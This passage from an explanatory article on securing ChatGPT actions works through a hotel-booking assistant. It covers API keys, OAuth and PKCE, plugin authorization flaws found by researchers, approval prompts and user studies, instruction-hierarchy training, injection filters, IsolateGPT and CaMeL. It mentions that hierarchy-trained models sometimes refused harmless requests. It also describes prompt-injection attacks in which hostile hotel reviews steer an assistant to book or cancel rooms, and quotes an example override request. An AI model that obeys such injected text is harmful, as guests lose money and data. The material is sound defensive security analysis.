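| OAuth | The individual user's | Which guest is calling, and what that guest has allowed | `bookRoom`, and anything that reads or changes a guest's data |

Omitting authentication can be sensible. OpenAI suggests it for a user's first interactions, because some people leave when an app makes them sign in. A hotel room search, for example, reveals nothing that the hotel's website doesn't already show.

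OpenAI recommends an API key for operations that are slightly more consequential than those offered without authentication but don't need each user to sign in. The key lets a service control access and see where its requests come from, and OpenAI encrypts it in storage. A key is less work for the builder than individual sign-in, but the service can't tell one user of the assistant from another.

### Canceling someone else's booking

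Imagine that the builder chooses the API key and adds an operation called `cancelBooking`, whose only argument is a booking number. A guest asks to cancel booking 8841, and the platform sends this:

```http
POST /bookings/8841/cancel HTTP/1.1
Host: api.hotel.example
Authorization: Bearer <the builder's API key>
```

The hotel's server checks the key, finds it valid and cancels the booking. It would accept the same key to cancel booking 8842, which belongs to someone else, so anyone who can influence the booking number in the call can cancel anyone's booking. A malicious user can type another number, an honest user can misread their own, and the model can confuse two numbers in a long chat. The number can also come from a hostile review, which makes the assistant a confused deputy acting with the builder's authority.

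Defenses against a bad server address or path don't stop this request, because it goes to the right server, its path matches the schema, and 8842 is a well-formed whole number.

Web developers made this mistake long before assistants existed. It arises when a server relies on an ID from the caller to decide which record to open. OWASP's 2023 list of API risks ranks it first, under the name "broken object level authorization," and ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* calls it the most common and damaging API vulnerability.

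*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* adds that the problem is worse when an attacker can count through the IDs, as with 8841 and 8842. Long random booking numbers would make guessing impractical. But guests forward confirmation emails and paste booking numbers into chats, so knowing the number still doesn't prove who is asking.

The repair has two parts. The hotel takes the guest's identity from a token it has verified, and then checks that this guest owns the booking. In simplified code:

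```python
def cancel_booking(request, booking_id):
    token = verify(request.access_token)
    require_permission(token, "bookings:cancel")

    booking = find_booking(booking_id)
    if booking is None or booking.guest_id != token.guest_id:
        return "Booking not found"

    booking.cancel()
    return "Booking canceled"
```

The model still supplies `booking_id`, but it cannot supply `guest_id`, which comes from the token. A wrong `booking_id` now produces an error unless it matches another of the same guest's bookings. The server returns the same error for a missing booking as for someone else's, so a caller can't use the error to learn which booking numbers exist.

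The hotel has to run this check, because the platform has no record of who owns booking 8841, and other text can override an instruction telling the model to cancel only the user's own bookings. If the hotel can't offer individual sign-in, it should leave `cancelBooking` out of the schema or complete the cancellation outside the chat, for example through a link sent to the email address on the booking.

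As with `bookRoom`, a hostile review could still lead the assistant to misuse the guest's own token, here to cancel the guest's booking.

Hiding the schema can't replace these checks. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) also found that a determined user could obtain the function schemas and arguments of assistants built on GPT-4. A builder should therefore design every operation as if it were open to the public.

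### How plugin services checked their callers

Many services behind the 2023 plugins did not check who was calling. Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, collected 1,038 plugins from OpenAI's store and found that outsiders could read the manifests of 368. The researchers used the API schemas linked from these manifests to send requests from outside OpenAI to the services of 332 plugins. They sent requests from three network addresses and at different times because some services answered only intermittently.

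The services of 173 plugins (52.1%) returned valid information. The results differed according to what the manifest declared:

| Authentication in the manifest | Plugins tested | Answered an outside caller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 141 (62%) |
| Some form of authentication | 104 | 32 (31%) |

Yan and colleagues classed all 173 as having broken access control, reasoning that developers had provided these APIs for OpenAI's use. That seems too strict for the 141 that declared no authentication, since some may have offered only public information. An open API can still cost its owner money, because outsiders can build it into their own products or overload the server.

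The other 32 are harder to excuse. Twenty-four answered unauthenticated calls even though their manifests required authentication, and eight answered when the researchers included a token from the exposed manifest. A declared authentication setting is therefore weak evidence that the service enforces it.

Some services that failed to answer also lacked a working check. Only 55 of the 332 rejected the researchers' requests for lack of authorization. Another 42 limited the rate of requests, and 62 returned errors such as "not found" or "access prohibited."

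The researchers reported the problems to OpenAI, whose security team acknowledged them but considered fixing them outside its scope. The researchers did not contact the developers themselves because there were so many, and they did not know whether OpenAI had passed the findings on. When they repeated the tests on April 9, 2024, the plugins' last day, the number of open services had fallen from 173 to 111. Some developers had probably added checks, but others may have shut down their services because plugins were ending.

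Some of these services kept running after the plugin store closed. Yan and colleagues found 417 of the plugins still available as GPTs, and 41 of those had services that still answered outside callers.

Accepting connections only from OpenAI's published addresses would have blocked the researchers' direct requests, but not requests made through ChatGPT.

### An OAuth sign-in, step by step

To check ownership, the hotel needs a token that reliably identifies the guest. OAuth provides one through a sequence in which the hotel, the platform and the user each have something to check.

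1. **Registration.** The builder registers the assistant with the hotel, which issues a client ID and a client secret, roughly a username and password for the assistant itself. The hotel also records the redirect address, the page at ChatGPT to which it may return users after sign-in. The builder enters the ID and secret in the GPT editor, along with the hotel's authorization URL, its token URL and the scope.

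2. **Departure.** The guest asks for a booking, and ChatGPT displays a button with the words "Sign in to" and the service's domain. When the guest clicks it, ChatGPT sends the browser to the hotel's authorization URL with the client ID, the redirect address, the scope and a random value called `state`. ChatGPT remembers which browser received that value.

3. **Sign-in.** The hotel checks that the redirect address is one it recorded for this client ID. It then authenticates the guest and asks whether to grant the requested permissions. The guest should check that the page belongs to the hotel and that the permissions make sense.

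4. **Return.** The hotel sends the browser back to the redirect address with a temporary code and the same `state` value. ChatGPT checks that this browser started the sign-in by comparing the value with the one it remembers.

5. **Exchange.** ChatGPT's server sends the code directly to the hotel's token URL, together with the client secret and the redirect address. The hotel checks the secret, confirms that it issued the code to this client and that nobody has used it before, and compares the redirect address with the one from the start of the sign-in. It then returns an access token.

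6. **Use.** ChatGPT attaches the token to each call that needs it, and the hotel verifies the token every time.

The browser carries a code instead of the token because web addresses end up in browser histories and server logs. Someone who finds an old code there can't exchange it if the hotel accepts each code only once.

OpenAI says the authorization URL returns the token in this exchange, which could confuse a builder because in standard OAuth the token URL returns it.

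The current guidance, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, recommends a further protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). ChatGPT would create a new random secret, the *verifier*, for each sign-in. At the start it would send the hotel only a value calculated from it:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

SHA-256 is a standard function that's easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. During the exchange, ChatGPT would send the verifier itself, and the hotel would repeat the calculation and compare the results. A thief with a stolen code couldn't complete the exchange without the verifier. PKCE also stops an attacker from inserting the code into another sign-in at ChatGPT, because that sign-in has a different verifier.

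The guidance requires every service that issues tokens to support PKCE. For an application that has a client secret, such as a GPT with OAuth, the guidance recommends PKCE but doesn't require it. OpenAI's authentication page for actions requires `state` and doesn't mention PKCE.

### Three checks that were missing

In 2023, the security research team Salt Labs found sign-in flows in which one of these checks was missing or ineffective. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) described three flaws, one in ChatGPT itself and two in the software behind plugins.

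ChatGPT did not properly confirm that the user had started a plugin installation, because the `state` value it sent wasn't random and an attacker could guess it. An attacker could begin installing a malicious plugin and get someone else to finish the installation by opening a link. The plugin would then be active in the victim's account without the victim's approval, and ChatGPT could forward the victim's messages to it.

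Carmel noted that many developers see little harm in this kind of attack, because it connects the victim to the attacker's account, not the reverse. The harm is easier to see with an assistant, since the victim keeps typing private information into the chat. The fix is an unpredictable `state` value tied to the user's browser. Lodderstedt and colleagues require this protection unless PKCE or a similar mechanism already provides it.

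The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that developers used to build plugins. When PluginLab issued the code that connected ChatGPT to a user's account, it did not authenticate the request. It accepted an account identifier from the caller and returned a code for that account. This is the same mistake as in `cancelBooking`, but it exposed an entire account.

Carmel demonstrated the effect with AskTheCode, a plugin that stored users' GitHub credentials so it could answer questions about their code. An attacker with a code for someone else's AskTheCode account could read that person's private repositories through ChatGPT, and the victim didn't have to click anything. According to Carmel, the flaw was in PluginLab's framework and affected dozens of plugins, although SecurityWeek described it as a flaw in AskTheCode. The framework didn't make users prove they owned an account before issuing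 a code for it.

Several plugins had the third flaw, which Carmel illustrated with Charts by Kesem AI. The plugin's sign-in page did not validate the redirect address, so an attacker could create a sign-in link with their own address. If a user opened the link, the plugin would send the user's code to the attacker, who could then take over the account. A plugin can prevent this by refusing any redirect address other than the registered one.

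Some plugins checked only the domain of the redirect address. Every plugin's redirect address was on the same OpenAI domain, and only the path showed which plugin it belonged to, so an attacker could direct the code to their own malicious plugin.

Salt Security (2024), the company behind Salt Labs, reported that all the flaws had been fixed and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited them. PluginLab investigated and found that the flaw had not compromised any user data. Yaniv Balmas, who led the research, told TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* that exploitation was "theoretically possible, but very theoretical."

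Carmel considered GPTs a major improvement on plugins, partly because ChatGPT warns users when it sends data to another company. But the warning doesn't fix flaws in a service's sign-in page. The PluginLab and Kesem flaws were in code that plugin developers ran, and a service that reused such code for an action would have the same weakness. Salt Labs also reported flaws in GPTs themselves, but withheld the details in March 2024 so that OpenAI could fix the flaws first.

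Carmel wanted OpenAI's instructions for developers to stress redirect checks, for actions as well as plugins. The current page still leaves room for a mistake because it tells builders who have several GPTs to register each GPT's redirect address or use a wildcard, "depending on risk tolerance." Each address contains the GPT's ID. A wildcard in place of the ID would match every GPT on ChatGPT, including an attacker's, which is nearly the same weakness as checking only the domain.

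Lodderstedt and colleagues rule out such wildcards. The service must compare the whole address character by character, with one exception for apps that run on the user's own device. A second comparison, during the exchange, could also catch a diverted code, but they observe that services very often skip it. The hotel should therefore register a separate address for each GPT, even if that makes more work for the builder.

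### Why the domains have to match

This assumes that the token goes to the hotel. A dishonest builder could try to combine the hotel's genuine sign-in page with a schema that points to the builder's own server. The guest would see the real page, check its address and sign in. ChatGPT would then send the guest's token with its call to the builder's server, and the builder could use the token at the hotel.

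Lodderstedt and colleagues describe this as phishing by a counterfeit server. It becomes possible when an application gets a service's address from whoever configures it, as ChatGPT does by design, instead of having the address built in.

OpenAI's domain rule blocks the combination. If the action's main operations are on the builder's domain, the sign-in addresses must be there too, so the builder can't use the hotel's. The rule also covers the token URL. If it didn't, a builder could keep the hotel's sign-in page but have ChatGPT send the code to a server the builder chose.

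OpenAI probably makes exceptions for Google, Microsoft and Adobe because large companies often run their sign-in pages and APIs on different domains. But the exception, as worded, doesn't require the operations to belong to the same company as the sign-in page. If OpenAI applies no further check, a builder could pair a Google sign-in with an unrelated server. The user's protection would then depend on Google's controls over which applications may request access, and on the permissions the user agrees to.

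A builder can also satisfy the rule by registering a domain that resembles the hotel's and putting both a fake sign-in page and a fake service there, because the two domains will match. The sign-in button shows the domain, but the guest can notice the fake only if they know the hotel's real domain.

### Tokens that do less

A token can still leak or be used for a request the user didn't want, so how much it permits matters. The hotel could define separate scopes for creating, reading and canceling bookings. An assistant that only makes bookings would then request only the scope for creating them. If a hostile review led the model to propose `cancelBooking`, the hotel would reject the call, even if the booking belonged to the guest.

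A builder may request too broad a scope out of caution or convenience. The hotel issues the tokens and decides which permissions each client may have, so it can limit the scope when the builder registers.

Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend restricting a token to the minimum access an application needs, and to one service or a small set of services. On every request, the service should verify that the token was meant for it and covers the requested action. A token that leaks from the hotel is then useless at an airline that relies on the same sign-in provider. They also recommend tying a token to its sender with a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

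The hotel also has to consider how long access lasts. It may give ChatGPT a refresh token, which ChatGPT uses to get new access tokens without asking the guest to sign in again. If a guest signs in to book one weekend, ChatGPT may still have access long after the stay. Short-lived access tokens limit the damage if one leaks, but they don't end ChatGPT's access. The guest needs a way to withdraw it, such as a page in the hotel account that lists connected assistants.

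The guidance on these checks is still changing. In December 2025, the working group that maintains OAuth published a draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), which extends the advice to cover newly discovered threats.

OpenAI has made the rules stricter for the 2026 plugins. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, ChatGPT cannot present a custom API key to these services, so the shared-key version of `cancelBooking` is no longer possible in that form. User sign-in requires PKCE, and the service must verify each token's signature, issuer, intended recipient, expiry and permissions. OpenAI says responsibility for these checks lies with the developer, "not with ChatGPT." A developer could implement all five checks and still fail to verify that the user owns booking 8841.

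## Does asking the user for approval protect them?

If a malicious review leads the assistant to propose a `bookRoom` call, the hotel can verify the guest's token correctly and still charge for a suite the guest never wanted. Only the guest knows that the request is wrong, so many platforms ask the user before sending certain calls. Zapier did the same in response to Rehberger's cross-plugin request forgery. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined.

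### What the consequential flag does

In an action's schema, the HTTP method and the consequential flag, which the builder can add to each operation, determine when ChatGPT must ask the user for approval.

| `x-openai-isConsequential` | GET operations | All other operations |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | The user must approve every call | The user must approve every call |
| `false` | The user can choose "Always allow" | The user can choose "Always allow" |
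| Missing | Same as `false` | Same as `true` |

A value of `false` lets the user turn the prompt off by choosing "Always allow", but doesn't turn it off by itself. A value of `true` removes that option, even for users who want it. This confused some builders on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *The requested action requires approval*, one builder had selected "Always allow" in the GPT's privacy settings but kept getting prompts until they changed the schema.

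The hotel's `searchRooms` action uses GET and has no flag, so a guest can allow it permanently. `bookRoom` uses POST, so setting the flag to `true` in its schema only confirms the default. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same flag, with OpenAI's name and similar defaults.

### When the flag is wrong

The defaults rely on the convention that GET requests only retrieve information. HTTP doesn't enforce this, so a server can cancel a booking when it receives a GET request. If the builder adds that operation without a flag, ChatGPT offers "Always allow" for cancellations. A guest who accepts it during a genuine cancellation will see no prompt if a hostile review later causes the assistant to cancel another trip. The builder can fix this by setting the flag to `true`, or the hotel can switch the operation to POST. A misspelled flag would probably count as a missing one, so the builder should test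 that the prompt appears.

A truly read-only call can still do harm through its arguments. In the free-text version of `searchRooms`, the model told the hotel about a guest's chemotherapy. That search changed nothing at the hotel, so the default treats it as inconsequential. A guest who chooses "Always allow" for a harmless search has also approved every later one, whatever the model writes in it. The builder could require approval each time, but then the guest would have to approve a new search every time they changed the dates.

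The third problem is that a builder can mark a payment operation as `false`. OpenAI tells builders to use `false` only for non-consequential actions, but its documentation doesn't describe any check that they follow this rule. In the forum thread *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, builders set a POST operation to `false` and reported that it worked. If the hotel's builder did this to `bookRoom` and a guest clicked "Always allow" on the first booking, the assistant could then spend money without asking.

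The flag therefore lets builders set the restrictions on their own actions. It helps an honest, careful builder protect users from the model's mistakes or from text written by third parties, but it is weak protection against a dishonest builder. Such a builder still needs the user to click "Always allow", but repeated prompts give the user a reason to do so.

### Why builders might still be the right people to decide

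The platform receives only a method, an address and a short English description of each operation, while the builder usually knows which operation charges a card. Many APIs use POST for searches because a complicated query fits better in the body of a request than in its address. ChatGPT asks for approval before each of these searches by default. Builders can add protection where the default is too weak, for example by requiring approval for a GET operation that retrieves medical records.

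Builders have complained about unnecessary prompts. In *API permissions asked every time for GPT action*, the builder of a news GPT objected that ChatGPT asked for permission each time it fetched the latest stories. In the thread about disabling confirmation, others said the prompts made voice chat unusable with GPTs they trusted. These complaints also have some security merit, because people learn to click without reading when the prompts they see never matter.

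One builder in *This warning will scare some users* wanted a single consent for each GPT, arguing that people either trust a vendor or don't. Another replied that the warning should scare people, and imagined a "kid safe" GPT that sent every question to an outside moderator, which then collected children's conversations. A single consent would also not protect against hostile reviews, which misuse the operations of a vendor the guest has good reason to trust.

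A reply in *Always allow button not displayed* put user safety firmly above builders' convenience. But builders have an incentive to put convenience first, because they hear from users who find the prompts annoying and may never hear from someone harmed by a missing one. The threads contain too few complaints to show how many builders weaken the flag for this reason.

One compromise would let builders add approval prompts freely but give the platform a veto over removing them. OpenAI has partly moved in this direction with the apps that are replacing actions. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users don't get an "Always allow" option for actions that need additional safety review, and ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action. But in Workspace Agents, another OpenAI product, the agent's builder still sets when users have to approve its actions.

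### What the user sees

OpenAI's current help pages for GPTs say that ChatGPT may ask for approval, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action, but they don't specify what the approval dialog contains. The builders in the thread about the scary warning, apparently writing before the GPT Store opened, described a notice that "some info" would go to an outside address. Users had to hover over the notice to see the data, and nothing explained what the call was for. One builder, whose GPT summarized videos, wanted the dialog to say that the GPT was about to search YouTube.

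OpenAI's newer apps show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. In developer mode, a setting for people testing their own tools, users can also expand each call to see its complete input and output, and a remembered approval lasts for only one conversation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

Even when an approval prompt shows every argument, it can leave out what the guest needs to know. A guest who sees `roomId: 204` isn't shown the price and can't tell whether the room is the cheap one or the suite, or whether the model chose it because of something in a review.

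Microsoft's dialog shows the data that Copilot will send, but the developer can write the question above it. A dishonest developer could put "Check room details?" above a request that makes a booking. Honest developers can also get descriptions wrong. Microsoft's own sample schema describes an operation that creates a reminder as one that creates a budget.

### Do people notice harmful requests?

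No published study appears to have measured how often people approve prompts from GPT actions or catch a harmful one. Studies from 2026 of other agents give some idea.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of the approval prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen and gave each person 12 requests, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user had told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text hidden in a vendor's note led the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name looked fine.

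| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

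People made safer decisions when they had more information, but took about twice as long. After statistical adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the study was too small to establish that it is better, since the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Participants also saw far more malicious requests than they would in ordinary use, which probably made them more alert.

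Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had the participants most like ordinary ChatGPT users, since it excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Its 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238) and 94.1% of the actions the task required.

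They clearly made some distinctions. Only 20.6% let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling, but 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, so approving it isn't obviously a mistake. Letting the assistant read the user's bank transactions, as 35.3% did, is harder to excuse.

A second group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for the people who decided on everything. Yan compared whole designs, so the results don't explain the difference. Some members of the second group were also recruited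 later, which weakens the comparison.

Coding agents ask for permission much more often, and people seem to pay less attention to each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

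Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests because they see so many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Anthropic used the results to promote an automated reviewer as a replacement for the prompts, but the failure rate is so high that a more neutral test would probably still find a serious problem.

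Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People may read plans more carefully because they are rarer and include more explanation, though plans also give people more to disagree with.

Software practitioners report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which can leak a diagnosis from a conversation.

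*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. One prompt named a script to run but didn't show the code inside it, just as `roomId: 204` doesn't describe the room.

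Someone booking a hotel will see far fewer prompts than a programmer, so the 5% refusal rate is probably too pessimistic for actions. The two studies of everyday tasks are a better guide. In them, people approved about a quarter to two-thirds of the requests they should have questioned, depending on the design. Suppose a hostile review steers 21 of 10,000 assistants, as in the earlier example, and every guest gets a prompt. If guests approve 40% of those bookings, about eight will still pay for a suite they didn't want. The prompt is worth having because it would prevent most of the losses, but the hotel and the platform shouldn't rely on it alone.

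### Approval by an administrator

In a company or university, an administrator can make some of these decisions once for everyone. The administrator has time to check who owns a domain, read the contract and inspect the schema, while an employee who gets an approval prompt mid-task usually wants to finish the task.

The main control for actions is the workspace's domain allowlist. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that the list applies only to GPTs created in the workspace. Administrators have to control outside GPTs separately, by blocking them or allowing only those the workspace's owner has approved.

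Allowing a parent domain also allows all its subdomains. This is convenient if one company controls them all, but some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain. An administrator who approved such a company's main domain would also approve every other customer's subdomain, so listing the service's exact address is safer.

An allowlist limits where data may go, but not what the model sends or why. If a hotel is on the list, an employee's assistant can still read a review containing malicious instructions and propose an expensive booking in response.

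Administrators have finer control over apps. According to OpenAI, they can allow reading but not writing, or choose individual actions, and can block any action a developer adds later until they have reviewed it. They can also restrict arguments, for example by allowing an email tool to send email only to addresses at the company's own domain. ChatGPT enforces such a rule on every call, regardless of how many prompts the employee has approved.

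Administrators can also choose when ChatGPT asks for confirmation, from every read and write to only important or sensitive actions. Members of a managed workspace can't override this by choosing "Always allow" for an app. People with personal accounts have no administrator to set this, and for some apps they can select "Allow all actions", which lets ChatGPT make changes without asking again.

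## Which designs limit the damage when the model is fooled?

If a guest approves a booking without reading it, there may be nothing left to stop a hostile review from costing them money. A platform can reduce this risk before the approval prompt appears, either by making the model harder to fool or by limiting what a fooled model can do.

The expected loss from a hostile review is roughly

conversations × chance of fooling the model × cost of each success

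Suppose the suite costs $900 and the review steers 21 of 10,000 assistants, as in the earlier example. Without approval prompts, guests would pay $18,900 for rooms they didn't want. Training that halved the model's error rate would halve the loss. If the assistant could only hold a room without charging for it, the loss would be zero at any error rate, but every guest would have to pay outside the assistant.

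### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, attributes prompt injection to models often giving untrusted text the same priority as the developer's instructions. It compares this to an operating system that lets any program control the whole machine. The researchers trained a model to give the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and text from tools.

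The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. A car dealer's assistant should comply if a user asks it to speak Spanish, because the dealer would not object, but it should refuse if the user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1.

To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text.

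"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore every instruction in text from tools. The researchers rewarded an attacking model when the instructions it planted in search results confused GPT-3.5 Turbo, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if those instructions weren't there.

The trained model's defense against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, rose by more than 30%, although its training included no jailbreaks. But the model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. A hotel assistant with this training might ignore both the hostile review and the hotel's own note about choosing a bed type.

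OpenAI has since adopted a more flexible rule. Under the October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, tool outputs have "no authority by default," but users can delegate authority to them. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the project's README file. The model should treat an instruction from a tool in one of four ways:

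- ignore it if it clearly has nothing to do with the task;
- follow it if the user clearly intended that and the risk is low;
- ask the user if they might have intended it but it could have serious side effects;
- otherwise, make a best guess and tell the user about the assumption.

A hotel's request to choose a bed type is relevant and harmless, so the assistant should act on it. If the hotel requests a nonrefundable deposit, the assistant should ask the guest. It should ignore an instruction in a review to book the suite, because that has nothing to do with the task. But the model still has to tell these cases apart by reading them.

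The same document calls for an agreed limit on what the assistant may do alone, including which tools it may use and how much it may spend. OpenAI suggests recording this limit in a structured form that the platform can enforce. A $300 limit that exists only in the conversation is just more text for the model to weigh. Software that compares the price with the limit would stop a $900 booking even if the review had fooled the model.

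OpenAI presents the Model Spec partly as a target. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI's production models don't yet fully follow the spec, partly because training lags behind the document and models can learn something other than what was intended.

### Later training

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) explains why this behavior is hard to train. A model may break a rule because the instruction was too complicated, not because it misjudged whose instruction took priority. It may also learn to refuse too much, since refusing looks safe.

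Their solution was to use very simple tasks. For example, a higher-ranked message tells the model to answer only yes or no, and a lower-ranked message tries to get it to say something else. A short program can check the answer, so the training doesn't depend on another model's judgment. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) compares GPT-5 Mini with an experimental version trained on these tasks:

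| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, on the new tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Win rate in chat against an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model became better at resolving conflicts without refusing more often, although its chat scores fell slightly. None of these rows covers a conflict between a user's request and text from a tool, like the one in the hotel example. But OpenAI also reports that the model resisted injected tool text better in two tests, so the improvement seems to extend to such conflicts at least partly.

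*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations of the highest-ranked instructions as the most serious.

### Filters that look for injected text

A platform can also have a separate program inspect a review before the model reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. Recognizing these attacks is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. If a review says room 204 has closed for repairs, for example, the filter can't check whether that's true. One 2025 attack, written as a routine work email, succeeded in 50% of tests that used a particular user request.

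In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can revise a review in private needs only one version that gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defense, got past published protections against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

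OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. In a December post quoted by Fortune (2025), the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved.'" Training still helps a great deal. OpenAI says most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But the company also recommends designing systems to limit the damage from a successful attack. It compares an assistant to a customer service agent who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds.

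ChatGPT has a safeguard of this kind called Safe Url, which looks for links that would carry information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, it either shows the user the data and asks for approval or blocks the request. OpenAI cautions that the safeguard guarantees only that the assistant won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself, not that a page is trustworthy. Safe Url wouldn't stop the booking of the unwanted suite, because that attack makes an ordinary call to the hotel and doesn't need to leak anything.

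### A separate model for each service

Iqbal and colleagues proposed isolating plugins in 2023 and then helped build a system that does so, *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024). It gives each app its own model and memory, in a unit called a spoke, and connects the spokes through a central hub.

Suppose a user asks for a hotel room near a meeting listed in their calendar.

1. The hub reads the request and decides that the hotel app should handle it, perhaps with help from the calendar app.
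2. With the user's permission, the hub sends the hotel's spoke the request and the data it needs.
3. The hotel's model finds that it needs the meeting's location and asks the hub for calendar help.
4. The hub replies with the format for the request and the format of the answer to expect.
5. The spoke sends its request, the hub passes it to the calendar's spoke, and the answer returns the same way.

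Ordinary software, not a language model, carries messages between spokes and drops any in the wrong format. Users have to approve the request for help, the message and the reply. The approval screen shows whether the hub predicted, before either app ran, that the two would work together.

This is a good defense against attacks like Rehberger's, in which a web page made ChatGPT read the user's email through another plugin. If a hotel review contained a similar attack, the hotel app's spoke would have to request access to the email app, and the user would see a warning that the request was unexpected.

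IsolateGPT offers much less protection against a hotel review containing an instruction to book the suite. The hotel's model reads the review and can also call `bookRoom`, so the whole attack can take place inside one spoke. Wu, Roesner and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks within a single app. IsolateGPT requires the guest's consent before an irreversible action such as a purchase, but that approval prompt is then the only protection.

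The researchers compared IsolateGPT with a version that had no isolation. IsolateGPT provided the same functionality on their benchmarks and stopped the attacks they tried between apps. It added less than 30% to the running time for 75.73% of queries. Frequent approvals are another drawback. A guest planning a trip with a calendar, a map and a hotel would have to approve several exchanges. The system can remember the guest's choices, but that weakens the check, just as "Always allow" does.

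### Writing the plan before reading the reviews

To stop a review from triggering a booking in the hotel app, the system has to separate the model that chooses API calls from the model that reads reviews. Willison proposed this two-model design, and Debenedetti and colleagues extended it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, describes how CaMeL works.

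1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the program gives the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the arguments and those records, and either allows or denies the call.

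If a guest asks for the cheapest room for two nights from March 12, the plan might look like this in simplified form:

```python
rooms = searchRooms(checkIn="2027-03-12", nights=2)
room = cheapest(rooms)
bookRoom(roomId=room.roomId, checkIn="2027-03-12", nights=2)
```

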